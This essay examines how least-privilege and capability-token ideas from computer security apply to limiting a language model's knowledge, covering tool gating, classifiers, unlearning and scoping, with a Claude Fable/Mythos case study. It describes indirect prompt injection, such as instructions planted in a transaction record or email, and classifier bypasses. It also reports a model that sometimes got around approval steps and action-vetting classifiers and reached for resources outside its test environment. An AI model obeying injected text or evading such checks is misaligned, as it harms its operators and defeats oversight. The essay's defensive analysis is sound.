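# Limiting a language model's own knowledge and skills to what its task needs

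## Least privilege, ambient authority and what a language model stores

Scoping a language model means limiting what it knows and can do to what its task requires. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have tried since at least the 1970s to give each program only the access it needs for its job. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Companies build customer assistants, coding tools and research aids on the same few general models, and each product includes everything its model learned.

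A pharmacy chain might put an assistant on its website to answer questions such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner or whether a repeat prescription is ready. The assistant needs detailed knowledge of drug interactions and the ability to explain them in plain language. It doesn't need knowledge of virology or the skill of writing exploits (code that uses a flaw in software to break in), but a general model comes with both. The pharmacy can already control which of its databases the assistant reads, but controlling which parts of the model's knowledge the assistant can use is much harder. Explaining why requires some terms from security and machine learning.

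### Access rights, by way of copying a file

The rule of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that fails, or that an attacker takes over, can harm only what it can reach. The rule also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have been responsible for a misuse.

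Suppose a user wants to copy the file foo.txt to bar.txt. The job requires the right to read one file and write another. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two commands that do this on a Unix system. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names, which are just strings of characters. It must open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might have named, which means all the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands the program two open connections, known as file descriptors. The program needs nothing else. (On today's systems `cat` still runs with all of the user's access, but it could do this job without it.)

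The first command relies on ambient authority, the power to use a thing just by naming it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define this as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door without a key, which opens when a worthy enough person walks up. `cp` presents no credential specific to foo.txt, so the operating system allows or denies access based on the account the program is running under.

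A file descriptor behaves much more like a capability token, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder called it a ticket. Whoever holds the ticket may use the file, and a program without one cannot even request access. The shell can also open foo.txt for reading only, so that a faulty copying program cannot overwrite the original. Passing on a weaker right than one holds is called attenuation. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, states that capability tokens "can be attenuated (restricted) but never amplified".

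Even a perfect token can't protect the contents of foo.txt once they have been copied to bar.txt, because anyone who can read bar.txt can read them there, whatever the permissions on foo.txt. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may touch directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can bring about, including through helpers. A user without permission to read a file can still have the authority to read it if a friend with permission keeps sending copies.

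Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a kind of accident that ambient authority causes, drawing on experience at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, collected usage statistics, so engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

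Nobody had broken a rule. The compiler acted for both the company and the user, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Eventually, the conditions for opening a file required fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". Capability tokens remove the cause of the confusion. The compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user gives it a token for the output file. A user who has no right to the billing file has no token for that file to give the compiler.

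### One tool call in a 2026 agent

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to send money or edit a file, and the program carries it out. Often the program carries out any request the model makes. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) found that in the coding agents it examined, naming a file inside the agent's workspace was often enough to act on it, just as naming a file is enough for `cp`. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, using its owner's rights to do what the attacker wants.

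Many developers respond by shortening the list of tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three widely used toolkits for building agents and found that all three let developers choose which tools to show the model, but none checked by default whether the agent was authorized to use the values in a call, such as the account receiving a payment.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds that check using capability tokens. Say a customer asks a banking agent to pay a bill. The agent looks up the balance, and the model then proposes a call to the tool `send_money` with a recipient, an amount and a declared purpose, `pay_bill`. A wrapper around the tools intercepts the proposal and passes it to a policy engine, which is ordinary code with no language model in it. The engine checks whether the policy allows that purpose, whether the agent holds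 a valid token for the balance lookup that must come first, and whether the agent's record of past behaviour is good enough, among other conditions. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for one action (write) on one resource (the account's transfers) in one session. The token lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call, so a second payment needs a new one. A separate gateway forwards the call to the bank's software only after verifying that the token's signature is valid, that it has not expired and that it matches the call.

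The agent may pass a token on to a helper agent in the same session, but only in attenuated form. Write a for the action, r for the resource, b for the number of calls, e for the expiry time and d for how many more times a holder may pass the token on. The helper's token, marked with primes, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

So a helper can get less time or fewer calls than its parent, but never more. Bouras and colleagues also let an agent give a helper access to only part of a resource. For example, an agent with write access to a whole source folder can give a helper write access to one file in it.

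An attacker could write an instruction into an old transaction record, telling the agent to send funds to a different account. If the model reads the record and obeys, the token's limits alone would let the payment through, because the action, resource, session and stated purpose all look right. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore had to add a rule that the engine records where each sensitive value came from and refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text.

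The system works well against attacks that need a tool. On AgentDojo, a public test set with 949 attacked tasks, attacks on agents running GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.23% of the time without the system and 0% with it. For the older GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Each figure comes from a single run, so I would not rely on the small differences, but the drop in successful attacks is far too large to be noise.

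Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policy. Others only needed the model to produce text, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Mellafe Zuvic reports the same limit for a similar control that uses tokens. The pharmacy could use such tokens to confine its assistant to one customer's prescriptions for half a minute. But if the customer asks for working exploit code, the model can write it in the reply without calling a tool, so no gateway would block it.

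### What the model holds

That reply comes out of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. Text enters in short pieces, words or parts of words, which engineers also call tokens (they have nothing to do with the security kind). The model converts each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Within a typical layer, a component called attention lets each position in the text take in information from other positions. Then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

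MLP(x) = W₂ · f(W₁ · x),

where x is the list of numbers at that position, W₁ and W₂ are large tables of weights, and f is a simple function that mutes some values and lets others pass. Many of the methods for taking knowledge out of a model act on these blocks. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every piece that could come next.

Training adjusts the model's weights. The model reads a passage and predicts each next piece of text, and the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that followed. It is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

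Pretraining repeats this over an enormous and varied collection of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to pharmacy customers. It can change all the weights, or keep them fixed and train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a table W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. An operator can add or remove the adapter without changing W.

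The prompt context is the text a model is given for one request: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the program has fetched. The model can use a drug leaflet placed in its context without having learned it, and doing so doesn't change its weights. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state without such a document.

### Why a permission has nothing to attach to

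In Saltzer and Schroeder's description of protection, the designer first divides information into partitions, then builds a wall around each one, with a door and a guard to control access. Everything inside a partition gets the same protection, so anyone who can get in can take any of it.

An operating system can restrict access to the file that holds a model's weights, but any program allowed to run the model can use all of them. The weights don't store virology and pharmacology in separate files. A training passage on how warfarin interacts with aspirin changes a great many weights slightly, and a passage on how viruses enter cells changes many of the same ones. After billions of such passages, a single weight plays some part in a great many facts, and each fact depends on a great many weights. In the simplest designs, every layer's weights help produce every word, so a question about viruses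 doesn't trigger a separate request for virology knowledge that the system could refuse. Knowledge isn't spread perfectly evenly, and several research groups try to find or create places where it is concentrated, but ordinary training isn't designed to concentrate it.

Classical security design does not fill this gap. In Miller and Shapiro's model, permissions govern access to things such as files and devices. Plain data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", so a program that can work out a number, even someone's private key, is allowed to have it. It is debatable whether a language model's knowledge should still count as a form of ambient authority.

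The word "capability" makes that argument harder to follow because it has two meanings. In security it means the ticket, and in AI it means an ability, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the capabilities of general-purpose systems. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) uses both senses. Its method hides risky tools from an agent until the agent needs them and has authorisation, but it doesn't change the model's own abilities. Below, "capability token" means the security object, a "competence" is a body of knowledge or a skill that a model can use, and a model's "scope" is the set of competences it should have in a given deployment. The pharmacy assistant's scope includes drug interactions but not exploit writing.

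### Ways of restricting a model

Developers can leave virology texts out of the training data. They can train a finished model to lose a capability, which researchers call unlearning. During pretraining, they can steer a capability into a module of weights that they later delete. They can build adapters or other internal switches that make a capability available only to users with permission. They can keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights, in an external store that checks access rights at each lookup. Or they can fine-tune or shrink a model for one deployment, so that the pharmacy's model is good at pharmacy and not much else.

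## Does a model's knowledge act as ambient authority?

The case for limiting a model's knowledge as well as its tools is that every request can draw on a power that nobody granted for the task. The argument has four premises:

1. One set of weights serves every request, so each request starts with access to everything the model learned.
2. Naming a subject is enough to draw on what the model knows about it, and the request carries no grant.
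3. Limits on tools restrict what the model does to other systems. They don't restrict what it can say or plan.
4. Some harms need only words, and others need only a skill combined with a tool that the task requires.

If these hold, an operator can limit the model's tools perfectly and still leave that power with every user and anyone else who can insert text into the model's context.

### The same weights for everyone

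According to *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026), a company usually runs its model behind a single address and serves all its customers from the same weights, because a separate model for each user would cost too much.

Companies sometimes switch models between requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the service to pass certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, so the service has narrower abilities for those requests. But a separate check must first identify these requests, and everything else goes to the full model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

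### Asking is enough

The `cp` command opens a file because the user typed its name. Similarly, a language model draws on its knowledge of warfarin when a user types "warfarin", and on its knowledge of virology when a user types the name of a virus. Often the user doesn't have to name the subject. When someone asks for help with a crashing program, the model draws on whatever it knows about memory errors, including how attackers exploit them. That fits the definition of ambient authority as power that its user exercises but doesn't select.

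A file name opens the file every time, though, and a model's recall is less dependable. It can state a fact correctly in answer to one wording and get it wrong in answer to another. This makes the knowledge harder to use, but it does so for everyone: the pharmacist gets the same errors as the poisoner. A determined user can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

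1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 20, that is about 88%. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is fairly easy with exploit code, because it either works or doesn't, but much harder with a chemical procedure. Poor recall therefore offers more protection for chemical procedures than for exploit code.

### Refusals, classifiers and vetted accounts

A bigger problem with the claim that a request carries no grant is that companies do check whether a user should get an answer. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and can stop the main model from responding, and they loosen these classifiers for some customers they have vetted.

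Refusals are the weakest of these as a check on whether a user is entitled to an answer. The model decides from context, most of which the user supplies. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. In that case, the model's only evidence of entitlement is a claim that anyone can type.

Classifiers combined with vetted accounts are a more serious check. They amount to an access list, a record of which users may use which resource. For the subjects that the classifiers cover, the deployed service does not give every user whatever they name. The premise that it does is true only of the model inside the service. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that refusals and classifiers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model".

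A classifier leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, just as an access list leaves a file unchanged, and operating systems have relied on access lists for decades. But an operating system compares an exact file name with an exact entry, whereas a classifier has to estimate what a passage of text is about and what the user wants it for. If a user finds a wording that the classifier misjudges, the model's full competence is available to them. Rauba and colleagues similarly argue that an output filter acts after the model has done the whole computation, so a user who keeps sampling may still get the answer.

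Vetting has a different weakness, which is that it clears an account for every task. Suppose a security firm has an account with the cybersecurity classifiers turned down. Its agent can write exploits when the firm asks for a test of its own network, but also while summarising an email from a stranger. If the email contains hidden instructions to write an exploit, the service lets the request through because the account is vetted. This is still ambient authority, though fewer people have it, because access depends on the account, as it does when an operating system runs `cp`. A grant that worked like a capability token would cover only the network test and expire when the test ended.

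Current practice combines controls inside and outside the weights. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists five: filtering the pretraining data, techniques applied after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Monitoring and access control do not change the weights.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic launched its two most capable products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. They differ only in their controls, and the system card, the technical report released with them, calls them "two configurations" of one model. Everyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The service sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user it had done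 so. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still in place. It therefore separated access by subject, which is already some way towards scoping.

Anthropic tested the classifiers heavily before the launch. In one test, where nobody was trying to evade them, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said at the time that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

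Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the ban covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The government had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company as saying that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

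Anthropic disagreed with the order, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It also said that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that the reported bypass got past only the outer part of this margin, without reaching anything dangerous. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

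Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. Even on its account, the episode shows why a wrapper makes this kind of dispute hard to settle. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable's classifiers as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. So when someone reports one gap, only more testing can show what else a user could reach through it. If the weights had lacked the skill, no gap in the classifiers could have exposed it. Anthropic could tighten a classifier, but it couldn't remove the hacking skill and leave the rest of the model running. It's impossible to know whether removing the skill would have satisfied the government, since the letter didn't specify the concern.

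The arrangement continued after the dispute ended. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described the two as "the same underlying model". Fable was available to all users, and Mythos was available by application to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

Anthropic also tried something closer to an internal limit, but quickly dropped it. The original system card, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, described hidden restrictions on helping people develop frontier language models. When the service detected such a request, it could alter the prompt, add a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to the model's internal values while it runs) or apply a small fine-tuned change to the weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After the launch, it switched to openly passing these requests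 to Opus 4.8. Users can't tell a restricted answer from the model's best work when the limit is hidden, which is a good reason to tell them what a deployment lacks.

### An assistant with no tools

Limits on tools don't prevent an assistant from explaining something harmful. If the pharmacy removed every tool from its assistant, a customer could still ask how to make something poisonous, word the question well enough to avoid a refusal, and get a clear explanation.

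Miller and Shapiro's idea of authority includes effects that a program brings about through others, so it covers text that has an effect only when a reader acts on it. The person who acts still bears the responsibility. Security organisations take this possibility seriously. FAR.AI's *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026) reports that terrorists increasingly use language models to develop weapons and plan attacks. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and the British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Neither measures how much the text helped, so they support the premise only in a general way.

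Texts also differ in how inert they are. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks includes the human effort needed to turn a jailbreak into an attack. Someone with a procedure for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practice, while someone with a convincing fraudulent email only has to send it. The objection is much stronger for the procedure than for the email.

Another reply is that the information is public anyway. Rauba and colleagues accept this, but they see a danger in a model explaining the material step by step to someone without the years of education that it used to require. Anthropic likewise counts help as "uplift" only if an attacker couldn't have got it from other sources, such as a search engine. The objection sometimes holds by that standard. If other available models could match what the June bypass produced, as Anthropic says, then closing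 the gap in Fable kept very little from anyone.

The case for withholding knowledge from a model is weak for textbook chemistry, which people can look up, and much stronger for skills that go beyond available sources. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The test used unpublished candidates, so the predictions could not be looked up. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

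### A coding agent with a shell

A coding agent has to build software and run its tests, so it needs a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives. A capability token can limit which agent uses the shell and for how long. But permission to run commands allows a very wide range of actions, and what an agent can do with it depends largely on what the model knows. With a weak model, the main risk is a clumsy deletion. A model of the Mythos class has what Anthropic calls agentic hacking skills, so it can use the same shell to survey a network, find flaws and move from one machine to the next.

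The operator should first restrict the shell by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the network or to anyone's passwords. Sandboxing is well understood and doesn't require changing the model. It won't cover everything, because some coding tasks need the network, for instance to download a library. A sandbox is also software, so a model skilled at finding software flaws might find one in the sandbox.

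Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, gives some evidence that this matters. When testers gave the models an impossible task, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach resources outside its test environment. But the testers found that it could sometimes get around approval steps and the classifiers that vet its actions. So the third premise slightly understates the problem. Tool limits restrict what a model does to other systems, but how well they hold depends partly on how competent the model is.

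Removing the skill also causes problems, because a programmer who knows nothing about security flaws will write code that contains them. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, but redirects requests for exploit development or penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) to its Opus models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards presumably account for the 5.1-point difference, apart from some noise between runs.

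### Would a well-behaved model need limits?

A pharmacist knows which drugs kill, and employers mostly rely on the character of people with such dangerous knowledge. If developers could make a model reliably good, restricting its knowledge might likewise seem unnecessary. Siddiqui and colleagues call this view "alignment sufficiency", where alignment is the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Their paper is the fullest reply to it.

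They argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal of its own. This means setting and enforcing limits on what a model does, so that neither ordinary use nor an attack can bring out a forbidden ability. Alignment, they argue, depends on context, because the right answer in a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a context that makes a harmful request seem acceptable, whereas a hard limit applies whatever the stated context. Their example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, which they would forbid in every context.

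Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available controls into three layers: the training data, the learning process, and the system around the finished model. Filters and other controls in the system layer restrict access to an ability without removing it from the model. Some of them can give firm guarantees for tools such as a banking interface, which training cannot do. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining the layers because each fails in its own way. They apply the same reasoning to the objection that knowledge is too interconnected to remove cleanly. They argue that even after imperfect removal, attackers need more time and money to bring out the ability, and most real attackers have limited amounts of both.

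This is a convincing case against relying on good behaviour alone. The paper is less convincing when it conjectures that capability control, rather than alignment, causes most of the performance loss from safety training. Its evidence is that models refuse too many harmless requests. But current training pursues both goals together, as the paper acknowledges, so over-refusal can't show which goal causes the loss.

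The paper's hard limits also differ from least privilege in that they apply regardless of context, which suits an ability that nobody should have. But writing exploits is legitimate work for a security firm and useless to a pharmacy, and an absolute rule can't allow it for only one of them. Scoping requires a limit that varies by deployment but that users can't change through their prompts.

### Where the comparison with access rights fails

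Miller and Shapiro's view that permissions don't govern plain data is a reason to doubt that a model's knowledge can be compared to ambient authority. This objection has a good answer when the model runs on a company's own servers, because the user doesn't have the weights. The user can have the company's machines apply what the weights contain, unless the company refuses. That is authority over a service, and it is fair to call it ambient wherever a request needs no specific grant. The answer fails for someone who has downloaded the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues note that such a user can bypass any part of the surrounding system, so only a limit inside the weights can restrict them.

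Even on a company's servers, knowledge lacks the features that make capability tokens work. Ordinary training spreads virology through the weights, so a token for it would have nothing to refer to. An operator can put "virology" on a list of permissions, but a classifier then has to estimate which requests it covers. The operator also can't list a skill that no one knows the model has, and the virus-shell result suggests that developers sometimes discover a skill only by testing.

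The subjects also have no clear boundaries. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that vaccine developers need virology that could also help someone make a pathogen. Attenuation is simple for files because reading and writing are separate operations. There is no such clear separation between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and Anthropic has already moved its line between them once, when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities.

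Finally, an operator can withdraw future access to a model but not the answers it has already given. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours of the order, but readers kept anything the model had explained during its three days on the market. Those answers are like the copy in bar.txt, which permissions on the original don't control. Distillation goes further by transferring the skill itself into a rival model's weights. Once the rival has learned from enough of Claude's answers, Anthropic's classifiers can't restrict how it uses that skill.

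## Deciding what a model should keep, and whether it can be separated from the rest

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper divides what a developer might remove from a model into facts, skills and tendencies. A fact relates specific things, for example that taking aspirin with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. A skill is proficiency at a procedure. Casper added skills after a reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that a model's coding ability doesn't reduce to a list of facts. A tendency is a type of behaviour, such as dishonesty.

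Facts are the easiest to list. The pharmacy can start from a standard drug reference, but its customers will also ask about grapefruit juice, alcohol, and what to do if a dog eats their tablets.

No reference book lists the skills an assistant needs to answer questions about medicines. To say whether two medicines are safe together, the assistant has to recognise a misspelt drug name, notice that two brands contain the same ingredient, convert milligrams into tablets and explain a small risk without causing panic. These skills also have other uses. For example, someone could use the arithmetic for reducing an adult dose to suit a child to calculate a larger dose of a poison.

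Tendencies are harder still, because the same one can be good in one situation and bad in another. Telling a customer to see a doctor is right for chest pain and useless for a mild headache. The pharmacy also wants an assistant that never deceives anyone, but it can't just remove "deception" from the model. As Roger Dearnaley noted in a comment on Casper's post, a model should still understand deception well enough to notice when a person is being deceitful. The pharmacy's assistant needs that understanding when someone invents a story to get a repeat prescription early.

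### Listing what to remove or what to keep

Deny-list scoping removes only the knowledge and skills on a list, while allow-list scoping removes everything except what is on a list. Casper calls these active and passive scoping, respectively. The pharmacy's deny-list might include exploit writing and virology, while its allow-list might include drug interactions, dosing, prescriptions and plain English.

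Casper's case for "safely-scoped" models starts from the observation that safety training doesn't remove a model's abilities. Jailbreaks kept bringing out abilities that developers had trained models not to show, and Casper cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid the safety training. Casper sees scoping as useful largely because it can prevent failures that developers can't bring out in testing or even imagine. Many of these failures can't happen if a model lacks every ability outside its purpose. Casper accepts that many systems will still need broad abilities.

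That reasoning favours the allow-list, which Hernandez develops in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness* (2025), an MIT master's thesis. Hernandez argues that because developers can't anticipate every attack or unwanted ability, they should specify what a model keeps and restrict everything else by default. Anthropic's virus-shell result supports the concern that developers can't foresee everything. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, including Hernandez, add that people don't agree on a full list of unacceptable uses. They would let an organisation's purpose set the limits of its model.

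But nobody can foresee everything users will need, either. An allow-list based on last year's questions could leave out veterinary poisoning, Polish, or the ability to recognise that a customer asking how many tablets are dangerous may be suicidal. Customers would then go without help they need, whereas an omission from a deny-list leaves dangerous knowledge or skills in the model.

It may also leave the customer with a wrong answer, because a model doesn't necessarily decline questions about knowledge it has lost. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, asked a model with 14 billion weights open-ended questions about hazardous biology. The original model got 57% of them wrong. After they applied a common unlearning method, it got 91% wrong and refused only 0.4%. An assistant with gaps in its knowledge therefore needs separate training to detect them and refer the customer to a pharmacist.

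Casper also warns of a "safety tax", meaning that a model trained only on tightly selected data might not be clever enough for the jobs people want it to do.

Computer security handles unforeseen needs by letting a program request more access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this to AI agents, recommending that an agent's scope change with its task and that any wider access require explicit authorisation. Its practical guidance covers tools, files and networks, where widening access is easy. An operator can do the same with a model's knowledge only if there is a quick way to restore it. Without one, an allow-list suits a general assistant much less well than a deployment like the pharmacy's, where the questions are fairly predictable and staff can take over.

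### A theorem about learning one thing and nothing else

Either list is useful only if a developer can remove one competence without damaging related ones. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a mathematical answer on whether this is possible, although it is about a different problem, in which a user wants an online service to do one task with some personal data and learn nothing else from it. The user's device turns the raw data X, such as a photo, into a representation Z, a list of numbers, and sends only Z. The service uses Z to predict a task label Y, such as whether the person is smiling, but could also misuse it to guess a sensitive attribute S, such as the person's race. Earlier researchers had hoped to train representations that contain only what the task needs.

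Stadler and colleagues measure both uses of Z by how much it improves the best possible guess:

task gain = log₂ [ P(guess Y correctly from Z) / P(guess Y correctly with no data) ]

leakage about S = log₂ [ P(guess S correctly from Z and Y) / P(guess S correctly from Y alone) ]

The leakage formula takes Y as its baseline because the service has to learn Y to do its job. What Y alone reveals about S is the task's "fundamental leakage", which no representation can prevent. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle at level γ if its leakage is at most γ for every possible attribute, including ones nobody has thought of.

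The theorem assumes that, for every input, each label has some chance of being the right one. Under that assumption, the task gain cannot exceed γ, so a representation that leaks nothing gives no task gain.

To see why, take an observer who has Z but doesn't know Y, and let L be the largest gain that Z can give this observer about any attribute of the input. Z helps with guessing Y only through what it reveals about the input, so the task gain can't be greater than L. Now tell the observer Y. If labels were certain, Y could rule out many inputs, which would leave less for Z to reveal. Uncertain labels rule out no inputs at all, and Stadler and colleagues prove that the worst-case gain then stays exactly the same. So

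task gain ≤ L = (L when Y is known) ≤ γ.

Suppose a pharmacy app predicts a yes-or-no label Y, whether a pharmacist will want to review a customer's question. Its only input is the attribute S, whether the customer takes a blood thinner, and half of customers do. Pharmacists review 60% of questions from customers on blood thinners and 40% of the others.

| What the app sends as Z | Review rates | Correct guesses about review: no data → with Z | Correct guesses about blood thinner: from Y → from Y and Z |
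|---|---|---|---|
| The exact fact | 60% and 40% | 50% → 60% (×1.20) | 60% → 100% (×1.67) |
| The fact, but wrong a quarter of the time | 60% and 40% | 50% → 55% (×1.10) | 60% → 75% (×1.25) |
| A coin flip | 60% and 40% | 50% → 50% (×1.00) | 60% → 60% (×1.00) |
| The exact fact | 100% and 0% | 50% → 100% (×2.00) | 100% → 100% (×1.00) |

Adding noise reduces both the leakage and the usefulness, and only the coin flip, which is useless, leaks nothing. The assumption doesn't hold in the last row, where the input determines the label. Y therefore already reveals who takes a blood thinner, and Z reveals nothing more. Stadler and colleagues prove that perfect least privilege is always possible in such cases, because the device can send the label.

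The theorem depends on the words "every possible attribute." If pharmacists reviewed 90% and 10% of questions, sending the exact fact would multiply correct guesses by 1.8 for the task and by only 1.11 for the blood thinner. The theorem still holds, but the attribute that leaks most is now an artificial one that nobody would mind leaking. It has ten values and splits the larger group at random into nine parts.

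Stadler and colleagues did find leaks that people would mind. They trained networks on about 13,000 photos of faces, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task and as the secret. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked by more than the task gain. For example, a network trained to detect smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was white. When they trained the networks to hide the leakiest attribute, the leak of another attribute always exceeded the task gain.

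### What the theorem means for a language model

This theorem doesn't rule out a scoped language model, because it covers a different threat. In the theorem, the user has a secret and the service is the adversary, whereas in scoping the operator is worried about the user and wants to withhold knowledge in the weights. A model that knows no virology can still represent a question about smallpox in full detail. Its internal numbers would reveal everything about the question, even though the model couldn't answer it.

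The assumption of uncertain labels fits language models, since most prompts have many acceptable continuations, but the definitions of privilege don't match. Stadler and colleagues define it as the ability to infer an attribute of someone's data, while Rauba and colleagues define it in a language model as the internal computation that a request can reach. An operator can reduce the computation within reach without hiding anything about the input.

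The theorem also covers every attribute at once, while a deny-list covers only a few competences. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower class of attributes might allow a better trade-off. An allow-list is closer to the "nothing else" that they show to be unattainable, but the theorem still applies to it only by analogy. Their experiments do give reason to expect separating competences to be difficult, because features a network learns for one task often serve others. How much this overlap matters has to be measured for each pair of competences.

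### The same knowledge for vaccines and pathogens

The hardest pairs to separate are in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Dearnaley's example is the skill of culturing a pathogen, which a microbiologist might use to make a vaccine or a weapon.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why the harmful and benign uses of a concept overlap inside a model. Both uses share technical vocabulary, so the model represents them similarly from the start. The earlier layers build general concepts that both uses need. And a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons.

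Lee and colleagues measured the overlap by recording a model's internal state just before it answered two sets of questions. One set was ordinary virology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the other came from WMDP, a test that stands in for hazardous knowledge. They reduced each state from 5,120 numbers to two. In a plot of these pairs, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region containing 90% of the hazardous ones. A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate the overlap, since questions that land on the same spot may differ in the other dimensions.

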